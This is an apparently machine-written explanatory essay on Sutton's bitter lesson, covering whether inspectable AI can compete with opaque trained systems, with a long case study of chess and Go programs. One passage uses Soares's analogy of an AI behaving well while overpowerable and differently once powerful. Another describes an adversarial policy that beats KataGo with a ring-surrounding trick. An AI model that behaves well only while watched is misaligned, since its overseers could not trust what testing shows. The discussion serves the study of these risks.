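# The bitter lesson as an argument against hand-designed, transparent AI

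## Sutton's lesson and the argument drawn from it

The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of artificial intelligence (AI) that the computer scientist Richard Sutton made in a short essay in March 2019. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation had, in the long run, outperformed systems that researchers had built their own knowledge into. The lesson is bitter because many of those researchers had wanted their knowledge to matter.

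Sutton wrote his essay for people who wanted better results, and it doesn't mention safety. But readers who worry about safety have found a discouraging argument in it. The strongest AI systems today consist of enormous collections of numbers adjusted by training, and their makers cannot say what most of the numbers do. Some people who fear such systems would much prefer an AI whose thinking people have designed and can check. If Sutton is right, the designed system may always arrive later or do less than a trained rival. Whether this follows depends on what "designed" means, and on whether the record shows a permanent disadvantage or one that arose under particular conditions, chiefly decades of steadily cheaper computation.

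### What Sutton claimed

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) attributes the pattern to the exponentially falling price of computation. Most researchers work as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge nearly the only way to get a better result. But that assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. Suppose the price of a calculation halves every two years. By the end of a three-year project, the same budget buys almost three times as much computation, and clever use of human knowledge about the subject may well help more than the extra computation. After twenty years, the budget buys about a thousand times as much, and a method that can use the whole increase will probably have passed one that cannot.

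Sutton named two kinds of general method, search and learning, that are not specific to any one subject and keep improving however much computation is added. Search means trying many possibilities and keeping the best, as a chess program does when it examines millions of continuations before it moves. Learning means adjusting a system using data or experience, so that people do not have to supply the knowledge themselves.

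Sutton illustrated the pattern with chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and summarized it in four observations. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and is personally satisfying to the researcher. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

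Sutton's lesson rests on the history of a few fields, which does not establish a law. He gave ordinary reasons for the conflict between using human knowledge and using computation. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to the approach they have invested in. Human knowledge also tends to complicate a method, which makes it less suited to running at a larger scale. Sutton conceded that the two "need not run counter to each other" and claimed only that in practice they tend to. His concession leaves room, in principle, for a system that is both general and readable.

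Near the end of the essay, Sutton makes a different kind of claim. He writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because these are all part of an endlessly complex outside world. They should build in only "meta-methods", which can find and capture that complexity themselves. If this is true, knowledge written by hand would fall short even if computers stopped improving, because nobody would ever finish writing it.

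Sutton asserted this more than he argued for it, and not everyone who accepts his history agrees with the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, hold that intelligence is intelligible in principle. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that claims of ineffability have an extremely poor record in the sciences, and that intelligence shows structure and regularities. A companion page, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, answers "Probably". It notes that before biochemistry, the force that animates living flesh might have seemed beyond human comprehension, and that researchers have already worked out how a small neural network does addition.

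The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A biochemist can understand how cells make proteins without knowing every protein. Similarly, someone might come to understand how a mind stores and uses facts even if there are far too many of them to write down.

### Why some people want a designed mind

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. Gradient descent then changes them in small steps, each of which reduces the network's error on a set of examples. For a single weight *w* and an error *E*, the step is

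*w* (new) = *w* − *η* × d*E*/d*w*

where d*E*/d*w* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the error is (*w* − 3)² and *w* starts at 1, the slope is −4. With *η* at 0.1 the first step takes *w* to 1.4, the next takes it to 1.72, and further steps bring it ever closer to 3, where the error vanishes.

Anyone can follow this for one weight. But a block of weights may have dimensions such as 4096 by 512 by 1024, an example from *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. That is more than two billion numbers, and nobody can read them in raw form. Engineers write ordinary, intelligible code, but as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, that code adjusts the numbers, and the AI is the result. When an expert says that scientists understand modern AI, this may be true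 only of the code that adjusts the numbers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says much the same of his own industry's systems. When one of them summarises a financial document, he says, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others. He likes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built", as a plant or a bacterial colony is. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, also by Yudkowsky and Soares, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that "recent advancements" had resolved the problem, and that researchers at the leading laboratories flatly contradicted the firm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the makers of the newest models still do not know exactly how those models think.

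A system is inspectable if a person can find out what it computes and why, well enough to predict what it will do in new situations. It is opaque if it works by learned numbers whose role people cannot state. A participant in the discussion under *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* distinguished the two by asking whether "why is it doing that?" has a straightforward answer. It does for bridges, planes and the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), but not for plant cultivars, most pharmaceutical drugs or trained networks, even though people made those on purpose too.

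The argument connects to safety through alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Tests show how a system behaves while it is being tested, but not necessarily how it will behave once it has more power. Nate Soares, in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), compares this to a country that is thinking of making a man called Bob its dictator and first lets him play dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while the townspeople can still overpower him, so the country learns rather little about what he will do once he commands an army. A good enough theory of Bob's mind would let people work that out beforehand. Similarly, programmers who need a secure program restrict how they write it from the start, because proving anything about an arbitrary finished program is far harder.

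### Three ways to design a system

In the comments under Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), a reader asks whether a transparent AI's source code would contain the fact that tires are usually black. If it does, the code must also contain every other fact of that kind, which makes it horribly complicated. If it does not, the code must define a learning procedure that discovers the fact. This procedure may be simple and legible, but so was the one used to train GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and a standard example of an inscrutable system in these debates. The dilemma is a good one, but it doesn't distinguish between several things that people may mean by a designed AI, which differ in what a person could read in them.

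Written knowledge consists of facts, rules or features that people put into a system by hand. For example, someone might write one line for the fact that tires are usually black and another for the fact that cars have tires. An inspector can read both lines, find out who wrote them, follow the steps by which the system infers that a car has something black on it, and correct a mistake by editing a line. The word "usually" causes difficulty because white bicycle tires, muddy tires and tires in old photographs all need lines of their own, and the lines interact.

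In a system with designed structure, people choose the parts and the connections between them, though the contents of the parts may be learned. A designer might provide one part that recognises objects, another that stores their properties, and a third that puts answers into words. An inspector could then tell that the colour of tires must be in the second part, and could cut a connection to see what the system does without it. But the stored colour might still be a few hundred learned numbers, which the inspector might not understand even after finding them.

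A readable learning method is one designed so that people can understand what it has learned. The system learns facts such as the colour of tires from the world, or from text about it, without anyone entering them by hand. It records them in a form whose meaning people know in advance. An entry might give tires a 95 per cent chance of being black, list the observations behind that figure, and show which decisions use it. An inspector could then predict from the entry how the system would describe a tire it had never seen. Gradient descent in its usual form is not a readable method because, although the procedure itself is easy to read, it spreads such a fact over a vast number of weights that also serve other purposes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation to which both Yudkowsky and Soares belong, spent years looking for the theory that a readable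 alternative would need.

Sutton's essay applies differently to each of the three. Written knowledge is his main target, and both his history and his remarks on endless complexity count against it. His attitude to designed structure is mixed. He listed objects, space and symmetries among the things people should not build in, but he also observed that modern vision networks use "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and he counted these networks among the winners. Convolution applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so a network that has learned to spot a tire on the left can also spot one on the right. Gary Marcus, in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), recalls that Yann LeCun, whose work on convolution became famous, justified it at the time by arguing that good generalisation requires some built-in knowledge of the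 task.

Some measurements suggest that structure of this sort can keep its value as systems grow. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the dispute between scale and structure, cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on neural force fields, networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these networks are equivariant, meaning that their design guarantees that if someone rotates the molecule, the predicted forces rotate with it. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted scaling laws, formulas in which the error falls as a power of the resources used, and found that the power itself depends on the architecture. The power matters more than any initial advantage. With a power of 0.5 (an invented figure), a hundredfold increase in resources cuts the error to a tenth; with 0.3 it cuts it only to about a quarter. The networks with built-in symmetry kept their advantage as scale grew, contrary to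 what Sutton's remark about symmetries would suggest. This symmetry is an exact fact of physics, though, and few facts about tires or people are as exact.

Choosing the purpose of a system, or of one of its parts, is also a design decision, and the bitter lesson may not apply to it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's claim about domain knowledge but distinguishes such knowledge from specialisation in a domain. As computation grows, people will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

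Sutton asked for something rather like a readable learning method. He wanted agents "that can discover like we can", and a procedure that finds out for itself what colour tires are fits that description. Requiring that people be able to read the result adds to his programme. His essay does not settle whether this addition is harmless or is one more human preference that will slow the method down.

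### The argument in four premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. With the term in hand, the argument against an inspectable AGI goes like this:

1. General methods have repeatedly overtaken engineered knowledge.
2. They will go on doing so until somebody builds AGI.
3. Inspectable cognition is engineered knowledge in the relevant sense.
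4. Whoever builds AGI first will build it with the most capable method available.

Therefore the first AGI will not be inspectable.

Premise 1 is there as evidence for premise 2. Somebody could grant the whole of Sutton's history and still deny that it will continue.

The history would be wrong if the winning systems owed their success to human knowledge. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, raised a version of this objection in 2019. According to the summary in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), he wanted to count the total cost of any solution and held that every solution so far had required substantial human ingenuity. Marcus had already complained that the AI company DeepMind removed less human knowledge from its game-playing programs than it claimed. Both are probably right about how much human work went into the winners. But this does less to undermine the ranking, which is all that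 premise 1 needs, because programs with some human design still beat programs with much more. A field in which built-in knowledge kept its lead as computation grew would be stronger evidence against the premise. The force-field result may be a small example.

The prediction in premise 2 would fail only if the conditions behind the record changed before anyone built AGI. Sutton attributed his lesson to the falling price of computation, so that cause would disappear if the price stopped falling. A shortage of data could have a similar effect. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* notes that when data and computation are not free, fairly general built-in structures help a system learn from fewer examples.

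The record might also be a poor guide to the work that remains. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus objected that all of Sutton's examples, from board games to speech and object recognition, are closed-ended tasks, while common sense is open-ended. The rules of Go specify every legal move and determine who wins, but no set of rules covers everything that may happen in a kitchen. This objection is weaker today than it was in 2020, because language models trained on huge amounts of text can handle many open-ended questions. Premise 2 could also fail without any slowdown if people developed a theory of intelligence so good that design caught up.

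The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In premise 1, "engineered knowledge" means the mostly written knowledge in the systems that lost in Sutton's cases. If the phrase means the same in premise 3, then premise 3 is false of a readable learning method, because nobody writes facts into it. If the phrase covers everything people design to make a system understandable, then Sutton's cases no longer support premise 1, because hardly any of the losing systems were general learners that lost because they were readable. The argument fails if the phrase changes meaning between the premises, so anyone defending it needs a separate reason to expect readable learning to lose as written knowledge did.

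Search, one of the two methods Sutton favours, is already fairly readable. *Limits to legibility* observes that when a program searches a tree of possible moves, its argument is a sequence of board positions. The learned network that evaluates those positions produces something like a feeling, which nobody can trace back to particular past games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined both, so people could have followed part of its reasoning but not the most important part. General methods therefore need not be opaque, but learning has been so far, and much of these methods' success has come from it.

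People may also keep gradient descent and try to understand what it is doing during training. *Intentional design*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, proposes guiding the later stages of training in this way. Ordinary training would still form most of the model's structure, and other models would help interpret and shape it. Nobody would write knowledge into the model by hand. If this worked, premise 3 would be false even though developers were still using the methods Sutton recommends.

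The best support for premise 3 is theoretical. Wyeth cites a proof by Shane Legg about systems that predict the next item in a sequence. The complexity of a sequence here means the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A short, elegant program therefore cannot be an expert predictor of a complicated world, at least until it has learned so much that it is no longer short. Wyeth adds that a perfectly compressed object looks like random noise, since any visible pattern would allow further compression. He thinks a short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but that it would learn and modify itself until it also looked like noise.

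This rules out an AGI that fits on a page, but not one that fills a library and that people can read, since a long text can be as clear as an encyclopaedia. A useful system also doesn't have to be perfectly compressed. Keeping the patterns visible would take extra storage and computation, which is one form of the transparency penalty, meaning the added computation, added labour or lost capability that comes with making a system inspectable. Premise 3 then depends on the size of this penalty. An inspectable system would remain competitive, that is, able to match its rivals at a similar cost and date, only if the penalty were small.

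Premise 4 depends on what people and institutions do. It would fail if governments banned opaque systems above a certain level of capability, if the leading companies agreed to hold back, or if the company in front chose a weaker method because it could inspect the result. Axios described a different situation in September 2026, with companies racing to build systems more capable than any human and no required oversight from any federal agency or outside body. It also quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as AGI, though this is a company's judgement of its own product. If one accepted that judgement, the first AGI would already exist and the argument's conclusion would be true of this race, but a slower or more regulated race might still have gone differently.

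### What Soares took from the lesson

Soares's 2023 essay uses the lesson more carefully than the four premises do. He writes that people in AI once tried to develop a working theory of cognition but did not succeed, and that the field then turned to engineering enormous networks. According to Soares, the bitter lesson suggests that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how those systems work. He says explicitly that the lesson does not show there is nothing to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally. He thinks researchers who study the insides of networks are helping to lay the foundation for a possible future science.

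He also says what that science would have to deliver. People who understood a trained system could write small programs by hand that do parts of what it does and that nobody previously knew how to write. They could predict its strange failures before anyone had observed them. Several separate teams with these abilities would hold competing models of how AI minds will work at larger scale, and could judge those models by their predictions. This is a stricter and more useful test of inspectability than asking whether engineers feel they understand their product.

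One understandable complaint in the comments under the essay is that Soares sounds like someone who says aerodynamics stopped being a science once people built planes. A defender of Soares replied that the problem is that engineers can't predict or explain, even inelegantly, how particular trained systems do what they do, so machine learning resembles ancient cookery and medicine more than modern chemistry. The reply is a fair description of 2023, and it shifts the dispute to the empirical question of how much people can predict about a network by looking inside it.

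Soares sees three obstacles to using any such science for alignment. Research that helps people aim an AI will probably help them make it more powerful, and sooner. Without a mature science, officials will struggle to tell real solutions from fake ones. And a theory of cognition will have to work on its first high-stakes application, although new theories often fail when conditions change. He notes that Newton's mechanics had passed a vast number of tests but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

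Soares expects the inside of a trained network to be a mess of hacks and coincidences, and he thinks a disentangled version would reach accurate conclusions faster and more reliably. This worries him because it would give new capabilities to people who have not solved alignment. He does not dwell on it, but if he is right, transparency may reduce performance less than the argument from Sutton assumes. In some cases it could even improve performance, which would make an AI that people understood the stronger competitor. Soares's first obstacle is therefore in tension with premise 3, and a pessimist who wants to rely on both would need to explain how they fit together.

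### Slower, impossible, unsafe

At most, the bitter lesson shows that an inspectable AGI would come later than an opaque one. A method that needs ten more years fails only if there is a race. People sometimes draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can build an inspectable AGI, but to establish that, one would have to show that no amount of time would be enough, which requires something like a very strong reading of Sutton's "irredeemably complex". Soares's wording, about the fastest path, concerns only speed.

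An inspectable system may still be dangerous, and an opaque one may behave well even if people cannot tell beforehand that it will. Wyeth doubts that starting from a short, elegant algorithm makes a system any safer once the algorithm has changed itself into something that looks like noise. He points out that even a simple program's aims can be hard to identify. The early training of a language model has a very simple objective, predicting the next piece of text, yet the resulting model may pursue aims that are not part of that objective. One of his readers said that being well understood often just means knowing how the AI will kill you. Wyeth still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to much safer algorithms, because people who had it could choose wisely what the system optimises. On his account, legible code does little for safety without that choice.

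## Chess and Go programs

Sutton's history begins with board games, and chess comes close to a clean test of how much performance an AI system loses by being kept readable. From the 1950s until the late 2010s, nearly all strong chess programs combined a search with an evaluation of positions that people had written term by term. Anyone who knew the game could trace a move back to its reasons. Chess programmers also settle disagreements by playing thousands of games between two versions of a program, so their records show when the hand-written evaluation fell behind and by how much.

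### How a classical program chooses a move

Most of these programs followed a design that Claude Shannon set out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). Shannon observed that a program could in principle play perfectly by following every continuation to the end of the game. But a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move and its reply give about a thousand possibilities, and a forty-move game has around 10¹²⁰ continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A practical program therefore has to stop early and estimate which side has the better position.

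The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, positive if White is ahead. Shannon's example, in a shorter notation than his, was:

*f* = 200*k* + 9*q* + 5*r* + 3(*b* + *n*) + *p* − 0.5(*d* + *s* + *i*) + 0.1*m*

Each letter stands for White's number minus Black's. The first six count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. The letters *d*, *s* and *i* count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all of which are weak, and *m* is mobility, the number of legal moves. If White is a pawn behind but has 15 more legal moves than Black, and everything else is equal, the score is −1 + 1.5, or +0.5. Shannon said that the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 were his rough estimates, and that counter-examples probably exist to any principle of chess.

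The program then looks ahead, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to positions worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, so White plays the move that leads to +1. This rule, known as minimax, works at any depth. Each line must end in a quiet position, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side is briefly a queen ahead and the formula gives a misleading score.

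Later programs used alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as searching every position but with much less work. Suppose the program has found a move for White worth +1, then finds that Black has a reply to the next candidate that leads to a position worth −7. White will not play that candidate, so the program can skip Black's other replies to it. If every position has 30 possible moves, looking two moves ahead for each side produces 810,000 final positions. Alpha-beta has to evaluate only about 1,800 of them if it examines the best moves first.

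A program of this kind can print the best line of play its search found, along with the terms of the evaluation at the end of that line. If it blunders, a person can find out whether the search missed a move or the evaluation scored a position wrongly.

### One position, scored twice

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008. In June 2021 it contained both a hand-written evaluation and a small neural network. A change by the developer Tomasz Sobczyk made it print both evaluations side by side, and NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces his example. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, but White has five pawns to Black's six, so Shannon's weights put White one point behind. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation gave the following middlegame scores, in units of roughly a pawn.

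| Term | White minus Black |
|---|---|
| Material, adjusted for the squares the pieces stand on | −0.73 |
| Imbalance (how the remaining pieces combine) | −0.21 |
| Pawn structure | +0.16 |
| Placement of knights, bishops, rooks and queens | +0.06 |
| Mobility | +0.83 |
| King safety | −0.27 |
| Threats | −0.46 |
| Passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) | −0.79 |
| Space | +0.37 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | −1.03 |

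White's pieces have far more freedom, but Black has the extra pawn, the passed pawns and the more serious threats. An inspector can question any of these entries. Without the entry for passed pawns, White's deficit would shrink from 1.03 to 0.24. The program deducts 0.99 from White and 0.72 from Black for danger to the king, and someone who thinks it underrates the danger to White's can look up the rule and change it. Stockfish also kept separate scores for the endgame, where the material deficit was about twice as large and the total was −2.14. The final score from its hand-written evaluation was −1.00.

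The neural network scored the same position at +1.54. The two evaluations differ by about two and a half pawns and favor opposite sides.

The network's score also has parts, but they explain much less. A simple tally of which pieces stand on which squares favoured Black by 0.57, while the network's other layers favoured White by 2.12. The reason for the reversed judgement lies in the second number, which doesn't break down into named terms.

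Sobczyk's change offered a partial substitute by removing a piece from the board, evaluating the position again, and recording the difference. By this measure, White's queen was worth 12.4 and Black's knight 4.82, while Black's pawn on e5 was worth 0.12 to White. A chess player might guess that the pawn blocks Black's own bishop on g7. That may well be right, but no one can check the guess against a term for blocked bishops, because the network has none.

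### Deep Blue

Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He describes its method as a simpler one based on massive search. He recalls that researchers who had relied on human understanding of chess dismissed this method as brute force and pointed out that people don't play that way.

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) reports that each of Deep Blue's special chips searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The machine had 480 of these chips, but dividing a search among many processors wastes effort, and it peaked at roughly 200 million positions a second. Hsu, who designed the chips, called speed important but "secondary". His team's main goal was to fit onto the chip every evaluation term in the chess books, along with terms for every known weakness of chess computers.

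Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who calls himself an interested non-expert on this subject, compared Sutton's account with a paper by Hsu and two other designers, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane. The designers describe an evaluation with roughly 8,000 features. One applies to a rook blocked by a pawn of its own side. If the pawn can capture an enemy pawn, it may soon leave the file, so the rook receives about half the value of an open file. The designers considered this feature critically important in the second game against Kasparov. They based many others on experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. People found out why the program had gone wrong and wrote down the correction, which is what inspectability is supposed to make possible.

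Nielsen rightly concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid of search and hand-written knowledge. The 1997 match supports the claim that enormous search beats modest search, and it undermines the hope that knowledge could replace search. It does not show that hand-written judgement was a handicap, since Deep Blue probably contained more of it than any rival.

Nielsen also complains that "ultimately", a word Sutton's main claim depends on, might mean five years or a hundred. He guesses that a self-taught program of the later kind would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, but admits he has no evidence. He also objects that Sutton considers only problems on which human understanding did poorly. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better algorithms have helped much more than faster chips in factoring large integers. One could reply that these tasks aren't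 AI, but as Nielsen says, this comes close to excluding the counterexamples by definition.

In all his examples, people can say exactly what a correct answer is. In chess they can do this for the legal moves but not for the value of a position. Shannon had already doubted that anyone would find a simple, exact evaluation function for chess.

### AlphaZero and the end of the hand-written evaluation

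DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017. The program received the rules of chess but no human games or chess concepts. Its neural network took a position as input and predicted the result of the game and a probability for each move. AlphaZero played against itself, using the network to guide a search, and gradient descent adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had favored and the results of the games. A better network improved the search, which then produced better training examples for the network.

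DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after about four hours. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers objected to the conditions of that match, but AlphaZero also won a longer one that DeepMind published a year later, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws. Of Sutton's two methods, search and learning, the advantage came to some extent from learning, because AlphaZero searched far less than Stockfish but judged positions better after using large amounts of computation in training.

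Stockfish nevertheless kept its hand-written evaluation for nearly three years after AlphaZero. Its developers rated version 11, from early 2020, 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. A player with that lead should score about 70 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. In October 2019 Stockfish had also beaten a descendant of Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project based on AlphaZero's method, in the final of a leading computer championship.

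On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish developers added NNUE to the program's evaluation. Japanese programmers had developed this type of neural network for shogi, a relative of chess. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of its previous calculation and run the network quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports the first tests. Over 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a score of 63 per cent and a lead of 93 Elo points. In 40,000 games with more time and more processors, the lead was 89 points.

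The neural network made Stockfish stronger even though it slowed the program down. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version examined more than 50 million positions a second, half as many as before. Halving a chess program's speed ordinarily lowers its rating by perhaps 70 Elo points, so the better evaluation of positions alone may have added about 160.

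The training method explains some of this. The developers trained the network to predict the scores that a search of moderate depth gave to millions of positions, so it learned to recognise immediately some of what the older program found only by looking several moves ahead. The searches used to train the earliest networks presumably relied on the hand-written evaluation, in which case that evaluation helped train the networks that replaced it.

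For a while Stockfish used both the network and the old formula. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a version from the same month that used the network when material was fairly even and the formula otherwise, which gained about 20 Elo points because the formula was faster. By 2023 Stockfish used the formula only in positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided. When the developers tested a version without it, that version was between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points weaker in three matches of 100,000 games each. The deleted code made up about a quarter of the program, and Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* calls it "probably the best of its class".

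*SF wiki exploration* puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network by the time the developers removed it, equivalent to scoring 19 per cent against the network. The apparent growth from 90 points to 250 is hard to interpret because the developers had frozen the hand-written evaluation when the network arrived, so the later figure compares a method under active development with one that nobody was trying to improve. Sutton's observation that built-in knowledge levels off doesn't obviously describe the period before the network, either. Stockfish 11 was 50 points stronger than version 10, and its developers credited changes to the evaluation as well as the search.

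### How much came from faster machines

If cheaper computation is the cause of the bitter lesson, we should be able to measure its share of progress. Chess suits this better than most fields because old programs still run. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches. In one, an old program runs on hardware of its own day, and the experimenter finds how little computation a new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on new hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old program needs to keep up. In the essay's invented example, the new program needs 1 per cent of the old machine's computation, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's. Software progress would then be worth a factor of 100 on small computers and 10,000 on large ones, and much of it would consist of learning to use large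 computers well. Sutton's account predicts a gap in this direction.

*Measuring hardware overhang* finds that better software has cut the computation needed in chess by two to three orders of magnitude. It estimates that a Stockfish with a hand-written evaluation could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, three years before Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so. So people who understood chess and search were improving their programs very quickly while chips also improved. The same essay finds that slow hardware weakens neural-network programs more, which gives some support to Nielsen's guess about 1997.

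More recent figures are harder to interpret. The Stockfish developers claimed about 80 Elo points a year between 2016 and 2021, but, as *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* warns, matches between versions of one program exaggerate the difference. Gains from software have also become harder to separate from gains from hardware. The developers trained Stockfish 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a strong Leela network. A user who downloads the program gets better play on the same laptop, which looks like a gain in software, but much of the improvement comes from computation that others have already done.

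### Go

Programs beat the best human players at Go about twenty years later than at chess. Go players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory, and a group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. Whether a group will survive may depend on a fight on the other side of the board, and nobody found a formula for judging this that worked as well as Shannon's did for chess. Sutton writes that researchers made enormous efforts to use human knowledge so that their programs could search less, and that all of it proved irrelevant or worse once search worked at scale. His claim is better supported for Go than for Deep Blue, because Go programs that relied on hand-written rules to judge positions never came near the best human players.

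AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, still contained a good deal of human knowledge. DeepMind trained its first network to predict experts' moves in about 30 million positions, then improved it through self-play. The inputs included facts that engineers had chosen and ordinary code had computed, such as the number of empty points next to a group and whether a stone could escape a ladder, a zigzag chase that often runs across the whole board.

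AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used neither the human games nor these inputs. Its only inputs were the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it was. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind noted that it learned ladders surprisingly late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

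Both programs used a form of tree search that people can follow. At each step the program explores the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average result predicted after that move so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it at the outset, *N* is the number of explorations from this position, *n* is the number that tried this move, and *c* is a constant. Take *c* as 1 and *N* as 100. A move with *Q* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.3 that the program has tried 60 times scores about 0.60. A move with *Q* = 0.50 and *P* = 0.5 that it has tried 30 times scores about 0.66, so the program looks at the second move next, even though its results so far are worse. Anyone can check this arithmetic. But *P* and *Q* both come from the network, and nobody can say in the same way why the network put *P* at 0.5.

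The search still adds a great deal of strength. On DeepMind's scale, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Chess networks have since become strong without any search. In 2024, DeepMind researchers trained one on ten million games to predict Stockfish's scores, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. This is grandmaster strength, though well below Stockfish's. A developer could now make such a program rely less on search, which is its readable part, but the program would be somewhat weaker.

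KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, restored some built-in knowledge of Go. Wu gave the network information about ladders and threatened groups, and trained it to predict who would own each point on the board as well as who would win. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, whereas ELF had used thousands of processors for two weeks. Wu estimated that KataGo reduced computation by a factor of 50 over comparable methods, and attributed much of this to general improvements that would also help in other fields. The gain from Go-specific knowledge matches Sutton's remark that built-in knowledge helps in the short term. It also shows that people with a small budget may need such knowledge even when someone with a large budget does not. Wu added this knowledge through extra inputs and training targets, which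 left the network as opaque as before.

### How amateurs beat KataGo

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network during training, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Ordinary amateurs could beat the program. Its most successful method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then slowly surround it. KataGo played as if the stones were safe until it could no longer save them.

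People could copy the method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer. The method also worked against other leading Go programs that the attackers had not trained against. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced the losses but did not end them, because a search that relies on the same faulty evaluations will often miss the danger too. Wu then added examples of the ring to KataGo's training. The researchers found new ways to beat the retrained program, and in a later study, newly trained attackers beat all three kinds of defence they tried.

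KataGo wins almost every ordinary game, but these defeats show that its strength in millions of games was poor evidence of how it would behave in a kind of position that good players never produce. Nobody predicted the weakness by examining the network. Soares's worry about Bob and the town concerns the same kind of failure, in which good conduct under familiar conditions is weak evidence of how a system will act under unfamiliar ones.

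A readable program would not necessarily have avoided the mistake. A few lines of code can correctly count the empty points around a group of any shape, and an inspector could confirm that they do. But that count does not show whether the group will survive the next thirty moves, and the older Go programs were weak because they relied on hand-written rules to judge this. Those programs also made plenty of errors, but their programmers could find the rule responsible.

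### What stayed readable

Stockfish still relies on alpha-beta search and now examines more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware, according to the notes for Stockfish 18. It can still show the line of play behind its choice, but since version 15.1 a score of +1 at the end of that line has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, rather than the value of a pawn. The new score is more useful as a forecast, but it doesn't include the reasons for the evaluation.

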